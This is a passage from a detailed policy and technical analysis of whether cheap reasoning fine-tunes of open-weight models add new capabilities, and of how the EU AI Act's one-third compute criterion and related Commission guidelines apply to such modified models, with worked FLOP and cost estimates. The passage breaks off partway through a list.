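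The clearest opposing evidence comes from agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained agent's lead widens as the number of attempts grows, the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. In *KARL* (2026), training raised the best score among k attempts for every k, and the agents solved tasks they had never solved before.

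The first of these papers still explains the gain as a shift towards strategies the base model already had, especially in how it uses the information it retrieves. Such a shift can give an agent what is, for practical purposes, a new ability to complete a task, even if it could already do each step some of the time. Suppose a task takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the task is about 1 in 1,000, and 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 80 per cent, the chance of completing the task rises to about 11 per cent, and a handful of attempts is often enough.

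Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning adds a new ability depends on what the base model can already do. If the model occasionally produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it has mastered each separate skill but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that the model happens to produce a complete solution during training. If it lacks the skills themselves, it must first learn them from examples. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some models that performed every separate skill reliably still learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. Training them first on a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills fixed this.

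On this view, very cheap reinforcement learning is mostly confined to elicitation. GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, and Cai and colleagues give the chance that G attempts form such a group as

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, one of Tina's groups of four attempts will contain both right and wrong answers about 0.4 per cent of the time. The nine-dollar run gave each problem at most one such group, so it had almost no chance of learning a solution that rare. A longer run with more attempts might find it. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *ProRL*, for the claim that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Imitation can teach a model steps it would hardly ever produce itself, because the teacher's traces can contain them. A cheap run on another model's traces is therefore more likely to add a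 new ability.

### How much of the gain survives retesting

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and a model's score varies from run to run because the model picks tokens partly at random. If it had a 37 per cent chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.37 × 0.63 / 30), or almost 9 points. The true figure is lower, because the model solves some problems on nearly every run and others on almost none, but it is still large compared with the gains at issue.

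Wang and colleagues published scores for all 17 saved versions of the nine-dollar model, which makes a fairer estimate possible. The versions solved between 6 and 14 problems, with an average of 9.8, or 32.5 per cent. The base model averaged 29.0 per cent over ten runs. On average, the versions therefore solved about one more problem than the base model, compared with six more in the headline comparison. Across all six benchmarks, the 17 versions averaged 46.0 per cent and the base model about 44.5, a gain of about 1.5 points, compared with a headline gain of more than 9. The average is slightly unfair to the method because it includes versions saved before training had much effect and after it may have begun to do harm.

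A different Tina model kept an 8-point AIME gain over ten runs, but even that gain looks fragile. The versions saved 500 steps earlier and 500 steps later averaged 30.0 and 30.3 per cent, also over ten runs, which is only about a point above the base model.

Gains from training all the weights can shrink over repeated runs too. Open-RS3, one of the $42 models that the Open-RS team trained from the same base, also scored 43.33 per cent on AIME in a single run but averaged 30.0 over ten. DeepScaleR, which cost $3,629, stayed at 37.0, so only its gain clearly held up.

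Test settings can affect scores more than chance does. DeepScaleR scored only 7.5 per cent on AIME 2024 in Akgül and colleagues' tests, where the prompt asked for a concise solution. In the same set-up, ReasonMaxxer raised Tina's base model from 43.6 to 66.2 per cent on MATH500. Wang and colleagues had measured that base model at 82.6 per cent with no extra training, so much of this gain may be performance that the prompt had suppressed.

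### Other subjects, and models that already reason

Tina's tests included GPQA, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. The base model scored 31.8 per cent, and the 17 versions of the nine-dollar model averaged about 35 per cent. The base model was tested only once, and chance can move a single score by about 3 points, so there may be no real gain. Imitation produced a larger gain in Sehanobish and Lovering's experiment, where a full adapter trained on reasoning traces raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the same questions from 31.6 to 50.7 per cent.

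The wider evidence is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than imitation did. It also cites work in which reasoning learned through reinforcement learning helped much less with general questions than with problems whose answers can be checked, and a case of a model improving by learning superficial rules of thumb.

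Many open-weight models now come with reasoning training built in, which leaves less for a cheap run to bring out. Khan and colleagues' adapters left Qwen3-0.6B's pass@16 on AIME 2024 unchanged at 36.7 per cent. Its pass@1 was 9.4 per cent, so the result also counts against their rule of thumb that a wide gap between pass@1 and pass@16 marks a model that will respond to training. *What Broke & Why* reports a 2.1-point gain on the much larger Qwen3-14B after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. These two results are limited evidence, since both come from one model family, released in 2025. They suggest that cheap runs add little in mathematics to a model that already reasons, but they do not show how such a model would respond in a field that its developer neglected.

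### Longer answers

Part of the gain comes from doing more work on each problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504 after reinforcement learning. At two operations per parameter per token, the extra text from this model of 4 billion parameters costs

2 × (4 × 10^9) × 3,256 ≈ 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP

per answer. After a million answers the extra comes to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a day's work for an A100 at its full rated speed. Whoever runs the model pays for it, and none of it appears in the model's training compute.

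Longer answers also affect the pass@k comparison, which counts attempts but ignores their length. The trained model writes about twice as much per attempt, so 64 of its attempts use roughly as many tokens as 128 of the base model's. With those numbers of attempts, the trained model solves 51.9 per cent of the problems and the base model solves 52.5 per cent. If both models use the same amount of computation to answer, the base model therefore catches up well before 256 attempts.

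Users could get much of the training's benefit by running the base model several times instead. With four attempts, the base model matches the trained model's single-attempt score, using about twice as many tokens as one long answer. This works only for users who can tell which of the four answers is right, which is easy for a programming problem that comes with tests and hard for open-ended advice. For users who cannot check answers, a more reliable first attempt is a real improvement, even if the base model already had the ability.

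Longer responses are not necessarily better. When Khan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, its responses grew from about 700 tokens to more than 1,200, but its AIME score did not change.

### What each account means for a regulator

If a cheap run mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, the compute used to train the base model is a better guide to what the modified model can do than the compute used to modify it. The same nine-dollar run produces a gain on one base model and none on another. The original developer could look for the ability before release by fine-tuning the model or sampling it many times, but ordinary testing may not find it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent abilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

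If the run adds a new ability, how well a compute threshold captures it depends on where the ability came from. When a model discovers it through long reinforcement learning, the model has to make a great many attempts, so the modification's compute rises with the amount of search, and a threshold can measure that. When the ability comes from a stronger model's worked solutions, most of the relevant computation went into building the stronger model. Training on a few dozen of those solutions can transfer some of its ability, but neither the base model's training compute nor the modifier's includes the compute used to build the stronger model.

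## When does EU law treat a modified model as a new one?

EU law has separate tests for modified AI systems and modified AI models. A system is a product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained network inside it, and becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and builds a product on it may have to apply both tests, and the two tests can give different results.

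### Modified systems and modified models

The AI Act's test for systems uses the term "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines it as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. High-risk systems include many that employers use to choose staff.

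Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. So does anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a substantial modification may also require a new conformity assessment. These rules don't depend on how much compute is used, so a company that takes a general chatbot and sells it for screening job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything.

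The AI Act has no test for when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new one, as the law firm Freshfields points out in the case of fine-tuning. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, acknowledges that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and recital 109 limits the modifier's duties to the modification. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 provide a test.

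| | Modified high-risk system | Modified general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test comes from | Articles 3(23) and 25 of the Act | Commission guidelines |
| What matters | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | A significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk |
| Role of compute | None | Use of more than a third of the original training compute indicates a significant change |
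| Original provider | Stops being the provider of that specific system | Remains the provider of the original model |
| New provider's duties | Those for a high-risk system | Limited to the modification, with further duties if the model poses systemic risk |

### The one-third criterion

In the guidelines, the European Commission says that most modifications should not make the modifier a provider. It cites its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. For general-purpose models, a downstream modifier is someone other than the original provider who is not acting on that provider's behalf. They become the provider of the modified model "only if" the change has a significant effect on its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The modification rules do not define "significant"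 or name a benchmark for measuring the change.

Compute serves as the practical sign of such a change, through the indicative threshold of a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The estimate C ≈ 6PD shows how this works. If the modifier trains all the weights, P is the same in both runs and cancels out:

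6PD_mod / 6PD_orig = D_mod / D_orig

The criterion then depends only on the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 18 trillion tokens, someone modifying it would have to train it on more than 6 trillion to meet the criterion. Training an adapter takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the threshold rises to about 9 trillion tokens.

The formula treats models equally whatever their number of parameters, as the Commission wanted. But among models of the same size, it sets a higher threshold for those trained on more data. For example, if two models have 10 billion parameters each, and one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion, their thresholds are about 4 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A modification that used 10^23 FLOP would exceed only the first threshold, even if it changed both models by the same amount.

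Modifiers may not know how much compute went into the original, perhaps because its provider never told them. If they also cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute fixed values:

- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These values can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and does not pose systemic risk, a third of its compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times the substitute value. A modifier can therefore become a provider after using much less compute if the original developer keeps its training details secret. This should be less common with open-weight models, because modifiers can often estimate the training compute from the number of parameters, which is visible, and the number of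 training tokens, which many developers publish.

### Why large modifications carry duties

The Commission gives three reasons for treating anyone who passes the threshold as a provider. Regulators and companies that build on the modified model may need to know how its properties have changed. A modification of that size has probably used a lot of data, which may raise copyright questions. And if the original model posed systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk.

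The data argument is weak for cheap reasoning upgrades. The s1 run used 1,000 examples and the best Tina run used at most 7,000 problems, so a summary of the training content would be short. The foreseeability argument is stronger because it does not inherently depend on compute. Even a few minutes of training on a stronger model's worked solutions might add something the original provider could not have foreseen.

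A modifier who becomes a provider usually has fairly light duties. The technical documentation need only cover the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data used to make it. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source releases can be exempt from some of these duties.

The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

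### The original provider's own upgrades

The one-third criterion does not apply to the original provider. Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general capabilities. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission explains that it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins because developers work in overlapping steps, for example by distilling a model or merging several sets of weights.

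The same training run can therefore have different legal effects depending on who carries it out. Alibaba could give its own Qwen model any amount of further reinforcement learning without legally creating a new model. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on the outputs of R1, it was modifying another company's work, so the one-third criterion would apply.

In the final version, only modifications by someone other than the model's provider can create a new model. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider's own modification could do so, according to the comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* puts the draft threshold at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the compute at which the draft would have presumed a model to be general-purpose.

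The difference is justified because the original provider is already responsible for the model, so treating its upgrade as part of the same model leaves no gap. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, assess the risks continuously. It must also track the compute it uses over the model's whole lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total will pass 10^25 FLOP.

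Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If later upgrades never create a new model, a provider could apparently upgrade an old model heavily and still keep the 2027 deadline.

It is sometimes unclear who has modified a model, such as when a company lets customers fine-tune it through an online service but keeps the weights on its own servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on a rented chip clearly controls the weights of that copy.

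### Whether a cheap change can count as significant

A training run that uses little compute falls below the one-third criterion, but it might still meet the broader standard of a significant change. The Commission's publications are inconsistent on this. In the guidelines, it calls the criterion "indicative" and says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. In its FAQ on the guidelines, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, but it also repeats the point about case-by-case assessment. On another page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it mentions only "significant modifications" and gives no number.

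Outside commentators have tended to put the broader standard first. *General-purpose AI models*, from the law firm CMS, describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also ties the shift in responsibility to a significant change in the model, and adds that fine-tuning may cause one.

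This reading has good support in the text. The Commission defines the standard by the effect on the model and uses compute only as evidence of that effect. It also admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. If compute alone decided whether a modified model counts as new, the Commission would have little reason to mention significant change.

But the guidelines also contain evidence for the narrower reading. The words "only if" make a significant change necessary, but not necessarily sufficient. The Commission also states that its test for general-purpose models can have exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may count if it is unusually versatile. The rules on modifications contain no such exception for a small training run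 with a large effect.

The notification rules also suggest that the drafters were thinking of large modifications. Anyone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, but a footnote recognises only two triggers at present, both compute thresholds: 10^25 FLOP in total, or the threshold for modifications. If a modification that used little compute could make someone a provider under the broader standard, the main text would require them to notify the Commission even though neither trigger in the footnote applied.

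The Commission could still pursue a modification that uses little compute but changes a model dramatically, though it has given modifiers strong reasons to expect that it will not. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, and a modifier who stayed below the one-third compute threshold could point to the Commission's own published explanation.

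The known cheap upgrades would make poor test cases. Tina's gains shrank to a few points when the researchers repeated the tests. The s1 gain was larger, but the tests cover only mathematics and science, so they do not show that the model can do a wider range of tasks. The Commission would also have to decide what counts as a capability before it could call the s1 gain a significant change in capabilities. The s1 run changed what the model does in ordinary use a good deal, but the change was smaller if capabilities also include what the base model could do with many attempts or a little training. The guidelines do not say which meaning applies.

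### Designation as a model with systemic risk

Regardless of compute, the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) of the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Training compute is only one of the criteria listed in Annex XIII. The others include the number of parameters, the data, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The European Commission wrote in an April 2026 version of its Service Desk FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. That could matter for cheap upgrades, because the best evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from agents that use tools.

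The threshold for designation is high, and it rises as the leading models improve. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that gets better at school mathematics falls far short of it. Designation could matter if a short training run brought a much larger open-weight model, originally trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, level with the leading models. If the original had already passed 10^25 FLOP, the Act would presume that it posed systemic risk, and its provider would already have the heavier duties that apply to such models.

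Designation also leaves open who should bear those duties. The Act places them on the model's provider. If the modified model is a new one, its provider is the modifier, but showing that it is new requires the same argument about significant change. If it is still the original model, designation would place the duties on the original developer because of a change someone else made to a copy. That would be hard to justify unless the ability was already latent in the original.

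Timing also limits the Commission's power to designate a model for its capabilities or impact, because the provider's duties begin only once the Commission informs it of the decision. By then, people may already have downloaded the modified weights. The provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation, and must give new and detailed reasons.

### When the upload is only an adapter

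Many modifiers publish only an adapter and leave users to download the base model separately. Neither the Act nor the Commission's rules on modifications mention adapters, so it is unclear whether an adapter is itself a general-purpose model, or whether publishing it amounts to supplying one.

An adapter on its own does not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which requires significant generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. An adapter supplies only the correction BAx, and without the base model's Wx it cannot write a sensible sentence. The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained, for example, cannot perform any such task on their own.

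Still, the maker of an adapter has modified a model. Training requires running the base model and the adapter together, and the modifier tests the combination, often under a new name. It is less clear whether the modifier has also placed that combination on the market. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. On a strict reading, the publisher of an adapter has supplied only part of the modified model, and the user assembles the whole.

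The strict reading would create an easy way around the rules, for large updates as well as small ones. A company that retrained every weight of an open model could publish only the differences between the new weights and the old ones. Users could add these differences to the old weights and get exactly the model the company had trained. The company could then escape a provider's duties by changing the file format, even if it had used more than a third of the original compute.

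The law is probably best read to mean that an adapter is not a model, but that publishing one for use with a named base model can amount to supplying the modified model. This reading fits well when the publisher provides software that downloads and combines the two. It fits less well when people attach an adapter to a model that the adapter's maker never tested, as Wang and colleagues did in the *Resa* experiments. The person who makes the new combination available then looks more like its provider. No provision settles the question, and it has little practical effect while adapter training stays far below the one-third criterion. It would matter a great deal if the Commission applied the broader standard to cheap upgrades.

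### What changed in 2026

The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as a draft on 18 July 2025. They are now available in all 24 official languages on the Commission's download page, which still gives the July date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the definitions of a general-purpose model or a substantial modification. It also left unchanged Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the main duties for general-purpose models, and the designation criteria in Annex XIII. The threshold of a third of the original compute therefore remains a Commission guideline with no basis in the wording of the Act.

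The rules for modified systems changed more. The main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product laws. When someone becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Regulation contains no similar provisions to help people who modify general-purpose models, although the guidelines acknowledge that modifiers may not know how much compute the original model took.

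The Regulation may also affect which authority supervises a modifier's product. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a company lightly fine-tunes an open model and builds a product on it, national authorities would normally supervise the product. If the modification made the company the provider of a new model, the AI Office would apparently supervise the product instead, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products.

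Another amendment limits an original provider's responsibility based on how difficult the modification is. From 2 December 2026, the Regulation bans certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems without adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". The Regulation does not define that phrase. An adapter that costs a few dollars takes little compute, but making one still requires training and some skill, so whether it is a significant modification could be argued either way.

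The AI Office has also issued a new FAQ on general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that part of the FAQ explains how duties may shift when another actor modifies a model, depending on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system. The one-third criterion does not include operational control, though this factor resembles the Commission's earlier remark about control over the weights.

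The Commission can change the compute thresholds without a new law. It must adopt a delegated act to adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold or amend the criteria in Annex XIII, and the European Parliament or the Council can block that act within three months, or six if either extends the period. The 2026 Regulation preserved both of the Commission's powers. The one-third criterion appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission can change it by revising them. It has promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop. It described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking" because it expected modifications to use more compute over time.

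## How far below the EU threshold does a cheap reasoning run fall?

The nine-dollar Tina run used roughly a hundred-thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute that would make its developers the providers of a new model. The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating compute, and their results for this run differ by a factor of about ten.

### The Tina run by both methods

The first method starts from the hardware:

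C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed achieved. Wang and colleagues trained the best Tina model on two L40S chips for about four hours. The datasheet from Cisco gives the L40S a peak of 362 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format they used. It also lists 733 trillion, but NVIDIA marks the higher speeds as including sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and that ordinary training does not use. At the 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the run comes to

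2 × 14,400 × (3.62 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 5.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The hour of testing does not count toward the threshold. GPU rental prices have since risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the L40S. At that price, the nine GPU-hours of training and testing would cost about $14.

The Commission's example model, which has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, can serve as a proxy for Tina's base model. A third of the example model's training compute is 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 10,600 times what the Tina run used.

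The second method counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of text. By step 450 the model had written 450 × 32 = 14,400 attempts. Each had at most 512 tokens of question and 3,584 of answer, which makes no more than 59 million tokens in all. Training an adapter takes about four operations per parameter per token, and writing the attempts takes about two:

6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (5.9 × 10^7) ≈ 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP

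This total is about 100,000 times smaller than the EU threshold. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model requires another forward pass, which could add a third to the total, but the result would still be far below the hardware estimate.

The likely explanation is that the chips ran at 5 to 7 per cent of their peak speed, not 50. A model generates its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle, and Wang and colleagues ran generation and training on the same two chips to save money. A modifier who uses the hardware method for reinforcement learning should therefore measure utilisation instead of assuming a pretraining figure.

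The second method has a weakness too, because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones. For a model with 28 layers and a width of 1,536, this adds at most about 11 per cent at 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it would nearly double the computation for the last tokens. A footnote in the guidelines allows the shortcut if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the text length, and every modern language model meets that condition. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, compared the text length with the model's width instead, and under their condition this model would not qualify for the shortcut at 32,768 tokens. Anyone who trains on very long reasoning chains should include the omitted computation.

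### A thousand traces on a larger model

The s1 run had a bigger model but a simpler procedure. Muennighoff and colleagues trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 traces, about 4.7 million tokens, and went through them five times. Repeated text counts each time. The Commission treats one of its own example models, trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens, as having seen about 10 trillion. For s1 the count is

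6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.35 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

The hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^19 operations for 16 H100s running for 26 minutes, each at half of its peak 989 trillion operations per second. The two results are closer here because imitation training keeps the chips busier.

If the base model was also trained on 18 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^24. The table compares this run with some larger ones. All the hardware figures assume 50 per cent utilisation, and DeepScaleR's also assumes that a GPU-hour cost about a dollar.

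| Run | Method | Compute (FLOP) | Times below a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, to the best version | Hardware | 5.2 × 10^18 | 10,600 |
| Tina, to the best version | Operations | 5.5 × 10^17 | 100,000 |
| Everything in the *Tina* paper, tests included | Hardware | 5.2 × 10^20 | 110 |
| DeepScaleR | Hardware | about 2 × 10^21 | about 25 |
| s1, 1,000 traces | Hardware | 1.2 × 10^19 | 93,000 |
| s1, 1,000 traces | Operations | 4.5 × 10^18 | 255,000 |
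| s1, the full pool of 59,000 traces | Hardware | 7.0 × 10^20 | 1,600 |

DeepScaleR cost $3,629 and its gain clearly held up in repeated testing, yet it too used only about 4 per cent of the compute needed to reach the EU threshold.

### What reaching the line would cost

An H100 at half speed performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports that most single chips rent for $2 to $7 an hour and that one price aggregator puts the median near $3.39. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025) gives a similar range, $1.49 to $6.98.

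| | Model with 1.54 billion parameters | Model trained with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| H100-hours | 31,000 | 1.9 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $62,000 | $3.7 million |
| Cost at $3.39 an hour | $106,000 | $6.3 million |
| Cost at $7 an hour | $218,000 | $13.1 million |
| Time on the 16 chips used for s1 | 81 days | 13 years |

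Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for the small model is lower, at about $39,000, because it implies a rent of about $1.25 per H100-hour. Crossing the threshold by reinforcement learning could cost well above any of these figures. On L40S chips at $1.60 an hour, it would cost about $136,000 for the small model at 50 per cent utilisation, and more than a million dollars at the utilisation that Tina's training seems to have reached.

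So a small company could cross the EU threshold for modified models if it started with a tiny model, but only a well-funded laboratory could do so with a model near the systemic-risk threshold.

### The criterion in tokens

The number of parameters cancels out of the criterion for any kind of training on a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. If a modification takes c operations per parameter per token, it crosses the line when

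c × P × D_mod > ⅓ × 6 × P × D_orig

which simplifies to

D_mod / D_orig > 2 / c

Reinforcement learning has a higher c than imitation, and so a lower share, if the writing of attempts counts at all:

| Kind of modification | c | Share of the original tokens | If the original used 18 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all weights | 6 | 1/3 | 6 trillion |
| Imitation, adapter | 4 | 1/2 | 9 trillion |
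| Reinforcement learning, all weights, writing included | 8 | 1/4 | 4.5 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning, adapter, writing included | 6 | 1/3 | 6 trillion |

The s1 traces averaged 4,700 tokens. At that length, someone training all the weights would need about 1.3 billion traces to reach the threshold, or 255 million if they trained on each one five times. Nobody improves a model's reasoning with that many traces. A run of this size is a second pretraining, which is in effect what the criterion detects.

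The threshold rises with the amount of text used to train the original model, so a smaller model can have a higher threshold than a larger one. In two more of the European Commission's examples, a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens has a threshold of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens has a threshold of about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training all the weights on another trillion tokens would take a quarter of the threshold compute for the first model and a twelfth for the second.

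### When the modifier does not know the original compute

The Commission sets a substitute threshold for modifiers who cannot estimate the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the substitute is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the ordinary threshold of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold falls by a factor equal to that compute divided by 10^23. For the model behind s1, assuming 18 trillion training tokens, the factor is about 35, and the cost of reaching the threshold falls from about $2.2 million to $63,000 at the median H100 price. The s1 run would still be at least 2,700 times too small. The rule therefore makes no difference to cheap upgrades, though it could matter to a company that does substantial further training on a poorly documented model. Such a company has good reason to look for even rough evidence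 of the original token count, because an estimate is enough to restore the higher threshold.

### What the Commission counts as training compute

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model that does not pose systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model that does, or that is being assessed for systemic risk, it is the cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Most cheap upgrades start from small models, so the narrower definition applies to them.

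Several items fall outside even the broader one:

| Item | Does it count towards the cumulative total? | What this means for a cheap upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No | The compute behind R1 and Gemini counts as zero |
| Training a reward model or value network | No | PPO's second network adds nothing, and GRPO has none |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Anyone who now trains on the s1 traces gets them free |
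| Generating private synthetic data, discarded samples included | Yes | Keeping 1,000 traces out of 59,029 means counting all 59,029 |
| Purely diagnostic testing | No | Tina's ninth dollar drops out |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No | Most of the $798 behind *Tina* drops out |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | A hardware estimate comes out too high unless the modifier subtracts this |

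The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Training at lower precision saves money but does not reduce the count.

**Attempts in reinforcement learning.** It is unclear whether the narrower definition includes the compute a model uses to write its attempts. GRPO cannot update anything without these attempts, so they arguably contribute directly. But the Commission mentions data-generating forward runs only under the cumulative total, and recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation separately from fine-tuning. That suggests the narrower definition covers only the runs that calculate and apply changes to the weights. I expect most modifiers to read it this way, since it gives the lower figure.

 

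For Tina, including the attempts raises the compute count by half. The increase can be much larger in other designs. If a model generates 64 attempts at each problem and the developer trains all the model's weights on the best eight, generating the attempts accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total compute.

**Data from a teacher.** The broader definition excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the compute the teacher uses to write unpublished examples. A modifier often cannot calculate the latter, because companies such as Google do not publish the size of their models. If the s1 teacher used 100 billion parameters per token, writing all 59,029 traces at up to 4,700 tokens each would have taken up to 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 12 times as much as the s1 training run. Once the traces are published, anyone who trains on them can leave this compute out of the count,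 although the resulting model is the same.

s1 used two Qwen models to filter out easy questions. The annex has no entry for this kind of selection, which is neither data generation nor a diagnostic test of the new model. Wang and colleagues' tests of 17 saved versions are a similar case. They look diagnostic, but the researchers used them to choose step 450.

When a developer combines sets of weights or starts from existing ones, the compute used to train them counts towards the cumulative total. This makes sense for the 10^25 threshold, but it cannot apply in the same way to the one-third criterion. Every fine-tuning run starts from existing weights, so a modifier who had to count the base model's compute as part of the modification would always exceed a third.

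Merging two models is harder to assess. Averaging their weights takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer. If the second model's training counts as part of the modification, the person who merges them may immediately become a provider. Otherwise, they may combine years of other people's work and stay far below the threshold. When both models descend from the same base, simply adding their training compute would also count the base twice. Two versions of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would add up to more than 1.8 × 10^25, although almost all of that is the same training. It would be sensible to count the shared training once, but the Commission does not say so.

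The figures for the original model's compute and the modifier's own compute may each be off by 30 per cent. If a modifier reports a ratio of exactly one-third, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 18 to 62 per cent. That matters to a modifier close to the threshold, but Tina would remain thousands of times below it even if both errors made its reported ratio too low.

### Many small modifications by different people

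Open models often pass through several hands. Suppose a company trains one with 10^24 FLOP, and unrelated people then modify it in turn, each starting from the last version and adding 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines contain no rule for adding these up, and there are at least three ways to count:

1. Compare each person's compute with the company's 10^24. Nobody crosses the line, though after four modifications the added training exceeds the original.
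2. Treat each version as the original model for the next person. The threshold then rises with every step. If each person adds 30 per cent of the running total, nine of them multiply it by more than ten and none becomes a provider.
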